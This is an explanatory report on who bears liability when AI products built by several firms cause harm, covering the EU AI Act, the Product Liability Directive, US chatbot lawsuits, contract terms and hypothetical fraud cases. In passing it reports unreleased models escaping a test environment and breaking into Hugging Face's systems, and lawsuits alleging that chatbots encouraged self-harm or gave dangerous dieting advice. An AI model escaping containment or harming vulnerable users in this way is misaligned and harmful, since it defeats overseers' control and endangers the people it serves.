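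CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper that drew on support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, applies the article to hypothetical cases. In the clearest case, a company connects a general chatbot to a tool that filters CVs and ranks applicants. This changes the chatbot's purpose, though not the model, and makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. A second company gives the same chatbot to all its employees. Its HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but some ask the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. It is unclear whether this company has also become a provider. If it has, so have many other employers, most of them without knowing it.

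Article 25 fits agents even less well. An agent with access to a company's systems may begin doing something high-risk that no one set it up to do. The article assigns responsibility to a firm that changed the system's purpose, and in this case there may be no such firm.

CERRE's hospital example comes closest to the problem of many firms contributing to one outcome. Four suppliers provide a hospital with linked systems. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate after the operation to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first supplier improves its estimates for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a "substantial modification". The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse, although its supplier has changed nothing and no firm has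 broken a rule.

### How much fine-tuning makes a new model

A fine-tuner can also become the provider of a general-purpose model, as distinct from a system that uses one. The Commission's test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the fine-tuner only has to document its own changes and new training data.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 33 times the amount that makes a model count as general-purpose. A company that adapts a model to a few thousand help-desk transcripts will fall far below it. The test is easy to apply, which was part of its purpose, and it spares small firms from documenting a model they did not build. But computing power measures only the effort put into training, and a small amount of training can change how a model behaves on the questions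 that matter to a user.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, Orrick, notes that if the fine-tuner's changes do not create a new model, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure those changes comply. Perhaps nobody updates the documentation, and the credit union receives an accurate description of the original model instead of the fine-tuned one it uses.

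### Who compensates a victim in the EU

The main new law on compensation is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by their defective products, which now include software. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the preamble counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

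All three firms behind the credit union's assistant could qualify as manufacturers. The fine-tuner made the finished product. The foundation model looks like a component, and its developer would be liable if a defect in the model made the whole product defective. The credit union would also qualify if it put its own name on the assistant and so presented itself as the manufacturer.

A victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm, which can then recover from the others under national law. A company that builds a small supplier's software into its product may, however, agree by contract to give up its right to recover from that supplier. No contract can reduce what the victim may claim, and a liable firm owes her the full amount even if someone else also contributed to the harm. This removes most of the difficulty of a long supply chain for the victim, who needs to find only one solvent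 manufacturer.

The directive may also keep a developer liable after a fine-tuner has altered its model. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. However, the directive counts a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, as a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service seems to do. If so, the developer could not escape liability by proving that the defect arose later, although it would still have a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. No court has tested this reading. If it is right, a fine-tuner's changes could be too small to make it a provider under the AI Act, while the developer remained liable to victims for the harm those changes caused.

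The victim must still prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order a firm to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that her account is likely. The firm may rebut these presumptions. The ad firms that kept PwC waiting had little to lose by delaying, but under this rule a firm that lost its records would risk losing the case.

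Developers can still avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. They may invoke this defence often, because researchers cannot fully explain why large models behave as they do. But a court could find that a developer who knows its model makes unpredictable mistakes has already discovered the defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, so a developer could face more risk for the same model there than in Germany, which keeps it.

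The largest limitation of the directive, Europe's new strict liability rule for software, is that it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. The credit union's member lost only money, so she has no claim under it. She would have to rely on Irish contract or negligence law, most obviously against the credit union. The retired teacher's loss was also purely financial. Scams offer the best evidence on liability in a supply chain, but the directive excludes purely financial losses like these.

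### Open models, late laws and a proposal that failed

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This exempts a volunteer who posts such a model online. A free product still counts as commercial if a business supplies it in the course of its trade, so a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other services might be liable for it. A firm that builds a volunteer's model into a paid product is liable for defects in that model as well as in the rest of the product.

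Under the AI Act, developers of open models need not write documentation for the firms that use them unless the model poses a systemic risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), open-source AI systems also fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk or covered by its bans or transparency rules. A fine-tuner that starts from a volunteer's model saves the licence fee, but may therefore receive less information about the model and have nobody to recover damages from if it fails.

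Many victims will have to wait to use the directive, because an individual generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three member states that had done so. Twelve had published or prepared drafts, seven, including Ireland, had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress.

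Products sold before the directive's start date stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers replace their models every few months, so most AI products will probably fall under the directive soon after each country adopts it.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people like the credit union's member bring claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a firm's fault caused the harm. The Polish government had hoped to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, but the Commission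 withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw little prospect of agreement among governments. A claimant with a purely financial loss must now prove fault under her country's existing rules.

### Chatbot suits in the United States

Early American cases involve more serious harms than lost savings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that made the Character.AI app, its two founders, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app. The founders had worked on similar technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them and paid to license the company's technology.

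In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The company argued that the conversations were protected speech, but she was not prepared to agree at that stage. The company did not use Section 230 in its defence.

The ruling on Google matters more for supply chains. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had helped build its model into the app. She also allowed an aiding and abetting claim, because Garcia alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave substantial help. LeadClick lost its case on a similar combination of knowledge and participation. Shavell's account of injurers who cannot pay explains why Garcia wanted Google as a defendant, since Character Technologies was a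 young company and Google could pay any likely award.

The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided what Google knew and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI trained the model and ran the app, which makes it the counterpart of a closed advertising platform, and it had no other firm to blame. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it instead argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

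His parents also sued unnamed investors, whom they accuse of pressing for an early release. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, a heavy user of ChatGPT, also named Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had approved the model's release. Plaintiffs are trying to extend liability to the firms that fund AI developers. Google's position in *Garcia* was unusual because its alleged role included the technology itself. An investor that only supplied money would be harder to hold liable.

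More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has yet to answer these accusations at trial.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's computers processed every message he sent, so the dispute will include whether that processing counts as knowing. Meta faced the same question when software had scanned a fraudulent ad.

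A supplier can also be liable for what its tool does in a customer's hands. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, after more than a hundred companies rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday directly for discrimination, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, even though the employers made the final hiring decisions, at least formally.

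### Blaming the AI or another firm

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2022 the chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay him about C$800. The facts are close to those of the credit union. The tribunal held the deployer liable without having to ask who had built the chatbot.

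Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers developers, fine-tuners and deployers, though any of them can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another firm was at fault. A narrower Utah law from 2024 bars a company from answering a consumer protection charge by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

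So a company in California can't blame the AI itself but can still blame its supplier. Texas's 2025 AI law favours companies more. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, only the state attorney general can enforce it, and it protects a defendant if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. This protection makes sense for a developer whose customer deliberately abuses its model, but it has the same weakness as the rule that holds only the wrongdoer liable for scam ads.

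California makes one party responsible for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Since January 2026, state law has required the operator of such a service to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. A person injured by a violation can sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation. The operator is easy to identify, but the duty does not apply to a developer that only supplies the model.

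### What developers' contracts leave to their customers

Contracts settle much of what these laws leave open. The table compares the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models over the internet, while Meta lets others download its Llama models. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta's Llama licence |
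|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the developer's liability | Generally what the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Generally what the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Excludes liability as far as the law allows |
| What the developer covers | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | Nothing |
| Main exceptions to that cover | Fine-tuning, combination with other products, the customer's own application | Modifications, combination with other technology, the customer's own data | Not applicable |
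| What the customer must do | Check that output is accurate and suitable; cover claims arising from its application | Check that output is suitable, with human review where appropriate; cover claims arising from misuse | Cover claims arising from its use of the model |

The indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs, covers claims by copyright holders but not claims by members who lose money because an assistant was wrong. Developers probably chose copyright because it worried business customers most, and because developers selected the training data and are the natural party to answer for it. The accuracy of answers about savings accounts depends partly on the customer, and the developer leaves that risk with the customer.

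Suppose the assistant misleads 500 members, who lose £300 each, and the credit union refunds all £150,000. It paid the fine-tuner £40,000 that year, and their contract also limits liability to a year's fees. The fine-tuner paid the developer £20,000. If both suppliers clearly broke their contracts, the credit union can recover £40,000, and the fine-tuner can recover half of that. The credit union then bears £110,000 of the loss and the other two bear £20,000 each, or 13%. The developer may well bear nothing instead, because developers generally do not promise that answers will be right.

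A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls firms like the fine-tuner the "squeezed middle". Their customers demand protection against privacy, copyright and regulatory risks, but the developer may refuse to give these firms the same protection. Like the sequential liability clauses in advertising, AI contracts push losses down the chain, towards the firm that deals with the customer.

The revised Product Liability Directive would change the first step, because under it a firm cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured consumer. The directive leaves claims between firms to national law, so a liability cap could still decide which firm ends up paying. If an injured person sued the credit union, it might owe the full damages but recover only a year's fees from its supplier.

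### The case for duties that fit each firm's role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper by the business software trade body BSA, defends a division of this kind. It argues that each firm's duties should match what it can know and do. Its account of what developers, "integrators" (firms that build a model into an application) and deployers each know matches the credit union's chain. BSA also considers the deployer best placed to decide how people should oversee the system.

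The argument resembles the economists' idea of the least-cost avoider, and making a developer responsible for penalty rules it has never seen would be pointless. BSA adds that privacy law already divides responsibility this way, with different duties for the company that decides how to use personal data and the contractor that processes it.

BSA's argument is about duties to act, so it doesn't resolve the hardest cases, in which everyone has met their duties and people can still be harmed. In CERRE's hospital example, each supplier did what its role required and patients were still at risk. If liability follows role-based duties alone, those patients bear the loss. The same happens to the credit union's member if the developer documented its model, the fine-tuner tested its changes and the credit union reviewed a reasonable sample of answers.

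A deployer that is close to the user cannot necessarily fix the problems it sees. The contracts support Brown's warning about small deployers, since a firm that cannot negotiate the liability cap is unlikely to persuade a developer to retrain a model.

European privacy law, which BSA cites as a precedent, also points to a compromise that combines role-based duties with joint liability to the victim. It sets separate duties for companies that decide how personal data is used and companies that process it for them, but if both are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from either one and leave them to settle the shares. BSA's paper argues for role-based duties and does not discuss joint liability.

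The table sets out the position in late 2026.

| Actor | Regulatory duty | Liability to victims | Usual contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | In the EU, documentation and a copyright policy, plus risk reduction for the most powerful models | In the EU, strict liability for injury, damage to private property and lost private data once national law adopts the directive; in the US, design claims have survived early challenges | Liability limited to a year's fees; cover for copyright claims |
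| Volunteer who releases an open model | In the EU, a copyright policy and a training summary; more if the model poses a systemic risk | None under the directive if the activity is not commercial | No liability accepted |
| Fine-tuner | In the EU, must make a chat assistant disclose that it is AI; full provider duties from December 2027 if the system is high-risk | In the EU, strict liability as the maker of the finished product, for the same harms | Limits its own liability, but may be unable to pass customers' demands to the developer |
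| Deployer | In the EU, oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems from December 2027; in California, a suicide-response procedure for companion chatbots | Contract and negligence claims, including for purely financial loss; also strict liability in the EU if it presents itself as the maker | Must check the output and cover claims arising from its own use |
| Investor or technical partner | No general duty as an investor | In the US, possible if it knew of the danger and gave substantial help, or supplied a defective component | Usually no contract with the deployer or the victim |

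## Whether the ad market's fragmentation recurs in AI supply chains

The rules on AI assume that a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer each control part of a product. Researchers have only recently begun to check how firms really build and sell these products, and they rely mostly on public documents, interviews and simulations. They have nothing like the billing records that PwC obtained, however slowly, for ads. On six points that matter for liability, the evidence so far supports this comparison:

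| Point | Open ad market | AI products | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hands | Several firms for each ad | Often several firms, sometimes one | Yes, and both markets have dominant firms |
| Who can see the harm | The victim, usually too late | The user and sometimes the deployer; a developer that runs the model sees the conversation but not its context | Mostly |
| Who can stop it | The buying platform, by closing an account | The deployer, or a developer that runs the model itself | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded ones |
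| Who profits from it | Every firm that handles a scam ad | Developers earn from use, but seldom from mistakes | Only for deliberate misuse |
| Whether firms know their customers | Often not | Often not, though some developers now check | Yes, but it matters less for honest mistakes |
| Whether anyone can trace it | Firms are hard to find, but the ad itself doesn't change | The conversation may survive, but its cause is hard to isolate | Partly; the difficulty lies in a different place |

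### How many firms are involved

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, represents the chain as a network. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything made with it. In the credit union's case, arrows lead from the developer's model and the help-desk transcripts to the assistant. The paper uses this network to study how faults spread and does not count real firms.

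*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded or owned whom. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, confirmed 45, found one error and could not check the other four.

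Some of these chains resemble the resale of ad space. For example, OpenAI supplies its models to Microsoft, and one document in the collection reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got access to them through a Microsoft licence. Two companies, ByteDance and Microsoft, could then stand between someone using a ByteDance product and OpenAI.

The top 10% of companies hold 80% of the recorded ties between companies and 85% of those that concern models. Concentration has tended to rise since the end of 2023. These figures need some caution because a search for 36 company names will mostly find deals that those companies made. The map also counts reported ties, not the money involved. The model market scores only 0.036 on the index that competition authorities use, where 1 means a monopoly, and this would normally count as unconcentrated. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue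 figures would show more concentration, which is probably right because few companies can afford to train a leading model. Google's position in advertising technology is similar.

Counting components instead of companies gives much larger numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly rely on depend on 11,508 software packages. Most of those packages could never cause a wrong answer about savings accounts, so the total is a poor guide to how many firms might be responsible for one.

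Other AI products, such as ChatGPT, involve as little fragmentation as ads on a closed platform. None of these studies measured the market share of such products, so it is unclear whether the credit union's three-firm chain is typical.

### How far along the chain each firm can see

Cobbe and colleagues described an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm knows little about the rest of its supply chain. This limit matters most for risk assessment, which requires someone to know both how the model works and where people are using it. The developer knows about the model and the deployer knows about its use, but often nobody knows enough about both.

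The chain can also change from one use to the next. A security system might send an image to a second company's facial recognition service only when its own software detects a face. An ad auction similarly brings together a different set of firms for each page view. Cobbe and colleagues based their analysis on how these services work and did not measure how much of the chain firms can see.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may not learn about a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only when several firms' components work together, as in CERRE's example of linked hospital systems. Disclosure rules can help when suppliers keep known risks confidential, but not when suppliers haven't found the risks.

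Firms may also decide that a problem is somebody else's job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023. Many did not think that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on the answers. Some thought the work belonged to people earlier or later in the chain. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this as "dislocated accountability". Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common the attitude is, but it is reasonable, because an engineer who maintains one component usually cannot know which products will include it.

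AI developers leave large gaps in what they disclose publicly. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, they averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of the drop. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people start using their models. The index covers only what developers publish, so a large customer may learn more under a private contract, but a small fine-tuner on standard terms probably won't.

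Cen (2025) said in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about the mapping project, that confidentiality clauses in private contracts also concealed many of the links between firms. Companies described the same relationship differently in press releases and in filings to the US financial regulator.

### Who can stop the harm

A developer that runs a model on its own computers is in a stronger position than a buying platform, because it handles every exchange with users as well as the customer's account. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) suggests that the leading developers may usually be able to react fastest and have the most direct view and control. The paper argues this without data on response times, and it insists that other firms in the chain keep their own duties.

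Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, and a conversation it does keep may look harmless, as the answer about the savings penalty would. A scam ad is easier to recognise, because a fake endorsement from a television presenter is suspicious wherever it appears.

Cobbe and colleagues noticed that providers' contracts let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with it. Providers can use that control to stop harm, but they can also cause harm with it. An update that fixes one customer's problem may break another's product, and the second customer may not find out until its users complain.

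A developer loses this control over a model once it releases the model for download. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can keep using it even if the developer deletes the download page and publishes a better version. Advertising has no close parallel, because a scammer's ad stops running on a platform as soon as the platform closes the account, though the scammer can upload the ad elsewhere.

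Fine-tuners can change the models they receive, but only up to a point. In an AIES paper, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small image models to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water in photographs, so a model can classify them by the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained the original models to ignore the background to various degrees, using several definitions of fairness, then trained them further under different requirements. The later training could undo the original requirement, but the stronger that requirement had been, the worse the final model's tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. The original developer's decisions can therefore limit what a fine-tuner can achieve, even when the fine-tuner disagrees with them. Later training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

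Unlike an ad, which can do only what its advertiser uploaded, an AI model can act in ways its developer didn't expect. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident. Suspending a customer's account would not have prevented it, because no customer was involved.

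### Who profits, and who knows the customer

Every firm that handles a scam ad takes a share of the criminal's money. A developer also charges for a wrong answer, but it would have earned the same from a right one, and repeated mistakes give the credit union a reason to cancel. This is the largest difference between the two markets. Developers may still spend too little on accuracy, because most of the harm falls on other people, but they would not lose income by making fewer mistakes.

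Deliberate misuse is much closer to the ad market. An AI provider earns money when a criminal pays for a model to write fake endorsements, just as an ad platform does when a criminal pays to run them. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers earn money from requests that may be unlawful. Nobody seems to have published a figure for AI like the one in Meta's internal documents, so the size of this incentive is unknown.

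Some firms also profit at several points in the chain. The map links Google and Anthropic, which develops Claude, in 44 of the 48 months it covers. Google appears as an investor in 40 of those months, and one company appears as the other's supplier in 34. A supplier that owns part of its customer gains when that customer grows, whether or not the growth is safe. In the ad market, Google similarly works for both the buyer and the seller.

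In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues reported a lack of checks on AI customers, which was much like the ad market's. Some developers have since become stricter. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government identity document before using certain advanced models. But anyone can still download an open model without saying who they are.

Cobbe and colleagues suggested borrowing the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, but warned that these would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. If the fine-tuner is the developer's customer, the developer learns nothing about the credit union by checking the fine-tuner. Identity checks are also less useful for AI than for advertising, because the criminal who cheated the retired teacher was hiding, whereas the credit union has its name on the website and would pass any check.

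### Whether anyone can trace the fault

Tracing an ad means finding out which firms passed it along. With a chatbot, the victim may start with better evidence, because she can save the conversation and the deployer may have a copy. But the wording of the wrong answer about the penalty may not show which stage of the chain it came from. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI model to a blended soup, in which nobody can separate the ingredients by examining the result.

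Records of how each model was made would help. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) compiled such records by hand for 15 families of foundation models and identified 1,161 datasets, models and other components, with 2,778 links between them. Some components were nine steps away from the finished model. A developer might, for example, filter its training data with another company's model, which might have been trained on text generated by a third company's model.

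The map for OLMo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, contains 681 of these components. Models with simpler maps may be at least as complicated, because the institute publishes unusually full records while other developers often leave out their sources.

Hong and colleagues describe a fault that shows why the records matter. An early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from text containing statements that Claude 3 had made up, and repeated them. Anthropic could investigate because it had made both models. If two companies had made them, the second would have needed the first to tell it where the text came from.

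Most public records are much poorer than these. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that the dependencies between models are often implicit and badly tracked. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports an attempt by D'Avino and colleagues to automatically generate a bill of materials, or list of components, for AI models. For 99.18% of the fields the software left blank, the information was either missing from the developer's public description of the model or in a section the software did not read. The figure combines the two cases, so it doesn't show how often developers left something out.

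Like the ad market's seller registries, these records rely on what firms declare about themselves, and researchers are looking for ways to avoid depending on those declarations. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* proposes inferring a model's ancestry from its configuration files and labels. In the ad market, Vekaria and colleagues checked registry files against real advertising traffic.

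Even firms that cooperate can mislead one another by accident. Suppose a hiring tool uses another company's software to read CVs, and a rejected applicant asks what would have changed the decision. The tool's maker can examine only its own model, so it has to combine its explanation with one from its supplier. Hopkins and colleagues proved that errors in such explanations can multiply at every step. If each step doubled the error, a mistake at the top of a chain of four models would be eight times as large at the bottom, not counting errors added along the way.

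Researchers have also simulated chains of small neural networks. The longer the chain and the more suppliers each model had, the more an explanation combined from the separate models differed from one based on access to the whole system. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would generally have had to change more about herself to get a different decision. The networks were tiny and the applicants were invented, so the error in a real hiring tool could be much larger or smaller.

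### A chatbot that gave dieting advice

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa from its website. Users had reported that it was recommending calorie counting and weekly weight-loss targets, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders.

Several organisations had worked on Tessa. University researchers designed it to give answers that people had written in advance, and a company called Cass ran it. In 2022, Cass added a generative AI feature that produced new answers. Cass's chief executive told the US broadcaster NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive told NPR that nobody had informed the charity and that it would not have approved the change.

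NEDA answered to the public for the chatbot, although it said it had not known that the chatbot could write its own replies. Cass, which had added that ability, explained it to reporters but did not otherwise answer for it. The public argument was about who had approved the feature, and it rarely mentioned the developer of the underlying AI model. Nobody is known to have compensated the users.

The case fits the accountability horizon well, because a change one step up the chain surprised the organisation whose name was on the product. Users raised the alarm, rather than any of the organisations involved. But NEDA was easy to find and could switch the chatbot off, so the harm stopped soon after the complaints became public. The same was true of Air Canada, which also had to answer for its chatbot because it was on the airline's website. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and both involved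 a deployer with a reputation to protect.

### When there is no payment to return

The retired teacher's bank took no part in the ad sale, but it could have blocked her payment, and in Britain it might have to refund her. Many AI harms do not involve a payment, so no outside firm can block or refund one.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguished between stopping a harm, fixing it, compensating victims for it and preventing it from happening again. They applied these remedies to a hypothetical health-care supply chain. One company's software turns doctors' speech into text for a patient-records system, and a second company's model reads the records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the speech software worse at understanding certain medical terms in some accents. The sepsis model then misses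 patients at high risk, and several hospitals stop using it. Its maker loses those contracts although it did nothing wrong, and it may not know that the speech software exists.

The outcome depends on how the market is organised. If one company owns the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault most easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and a hospital can't drop one product without losing the rest. Closed ad platforms have a similar problem. If one company supplies all the models and another runs the records system, the company running the records system is well placed to notice the change, though hospitals may still have no other supplier of models. If every product comes from a different firm, a hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but that won't help if the new one depends on the same speech software.

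The researchers warn that such chains can produce a "nobody's fault" situation, in which each firm plausibly blames another. Their example is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show how little a refund would achieve. A hospital could recover its fees for the sepsis model while the patients the model missed received nothing. The credit union's member is in a better position than most because the credit union itself charged her the penalty and can give it back.

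## Tested liability rules applied to one AI product

A hypothetical fraud is a fair test of the liability rules that lawmakers have already tried for ads and payments, because stolen savings are easier to remedy than a missed diagnosis.

Suppose a small British firm buys access to a developer's model over the internet and trains it further on articles about investing. An online broker puts the resulting investment assistant in its app. Criminals had planted some of the articles to promote a fund that doesn't exist. The assistant recommends the fund, and 1,000 users each send £500 to an overseas account, so Britain's refund rule for bank transfers doesn't apply. The criminals disappear with the £500,000.

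All three firms could have reduced the risk. The developer had trained its model to send people who wanted investment tips to a qualified adviser, but extra training by the small firm (the fine-tuner) weakened that safeguard without anyone noticing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which even harmless training material had this effect. The fine-tuner never asked who had written the articles. The broker (the deployer) could have compared each recommended fund with the financial regulator's list of authorised firms. Suppose that check would have cost the broker £15,000 a year and cut the chance of such a loss from 10% to 2%. It would have been worth paying for, because it would have prevented an expected loss of £40,000.

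After 700 users had paid, the broker reported the fund to the developer. The developer did nothing, and another 300 users lost their money.

The table applies five rules to this case. It treats each rule as the only one in force.

| Rule | Who bears the £500,000 if every firm can pay | What users recover if the broker has only £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The broker pays alone | Broker | £100,000 (£100 each) |
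| The broker pays, then recovers losses after notice from the developer | Broker £350,000, developer £150,000 | £250,000 (£250 each) |
| The developer and the broker split the loss evenly | £250,000 each | £350,000 (£350 each) |
| The developer must verify its business customers or face fines | Users; any fine goes to the state | Nothing |
| Firms must only disclose risks | Users | Nothing |

### The broker pays alone

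Users know whom to claim from under this rule, because the broker's name is on the app. But they can recover only what the broker has. (Britain has a compensation scheme for customers of failed financial firms, which the table ignores because most deployers of AI have nothing like it.)

As in Shavell's example of a firm that cannot pay in full, the broker's shortage of money also gives it less reason to take precautions. A broker that could pay the full £500,000 would save £40,000 in expected payments by checking the funds, so it would spend £15,000 on the check. A broker with £100,000 would save only £8,000, so it would skip the check. Britain's refund rule largely avoids this problem because banks can usually pay.

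The developer and the fine-tuner have no reason to change anything except to keep a customer. The broker can sue the fine-tuner for breach of contract, but standard terms would probably limit the claim to a year's fees. A richer broker could escape most of the liability by running the assistant through a subsidiary with little money.

### The broker recovers losses after notice

Here the developer reimburses the broker for the last 300 users, as platforms will reimburse banks for some frauds under the EU's new payment rules. If the broker goes bankrupt, its £150,000 claim against the developer is an asset its creditors can share, so the users' recovery rises to £250,000.

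The rule gives the developer a reason to act quickly on reports, much as Taiwan's 24-hour deadline did for Meta, but no reason to look for problems before a report arrives. It gives the broker a reason to watch its assistant and report early. However, once the broker has sent the report, further losses cost it nothing, so it can leave the assistant running while it waits for an answer. A better rule would refuse recourse for losses the broker could have prevented by switching the assistant off, which in this case might be the whole £150,000.

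Unless the law forbids it, developers could evade the rule by making the fine-tuner and the broker promise to cover any such claims. They could also keep asking for more evidence. The broker may not know how to reach the developer and may write to the fine-tuner instead, which has no duty to pass the report on. The criminals can also rename the fund, so the old report no longer describes it.

### An even split

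If the law makes each firm responsible only for its own half, users lose the £150,000 that the broker can't pay. If the developer must also cover that amount, users recover everything and the developer pays £400,000.

A solvent broker would still buy the check, because it costs £15,000 and would reduce the broker's expected payments by £20,000. If the check cost more than £20,000, the broker would skip it, as the bank did in the earlier example. The split changes nothing for the broker with £100,000, because its half is more than it owns.

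The developer gains a reason to care how its customers use the model. It could refuse to supply investment assistants unless someone checks the funds. But the developer supplies the fine-tuner and may never have heard of the broker. The fine-tuner, which chose the articles, pays nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against leaving out any firm that could have reduced the harm.

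Britain's even split between banks only weakly supports this version, because the receiving bank holds the criminal's account, while the developer has no dealings with the fund. The developer could also ban investment advice in its standard terms, keep collecting fees from firms that ignore the ban, and then argue that it never agreed to this use.

### Verifying the developer's customers

The fine-tuner and the broker are honest firms and, like the credit union, would pass any identity check. The fund is not anyone's customer, so no one checks it. The developer has met its duty, so it pays no fine, and the users lose as much as they would have without the rule.

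A duty to recommend only authorised funds would be a closer equivalent of Google's licence check on financial advertisers. The broker or the fine-tuner would have to bear that duty, since a general-purpose developer has no reason to keep a list of British investment firms.

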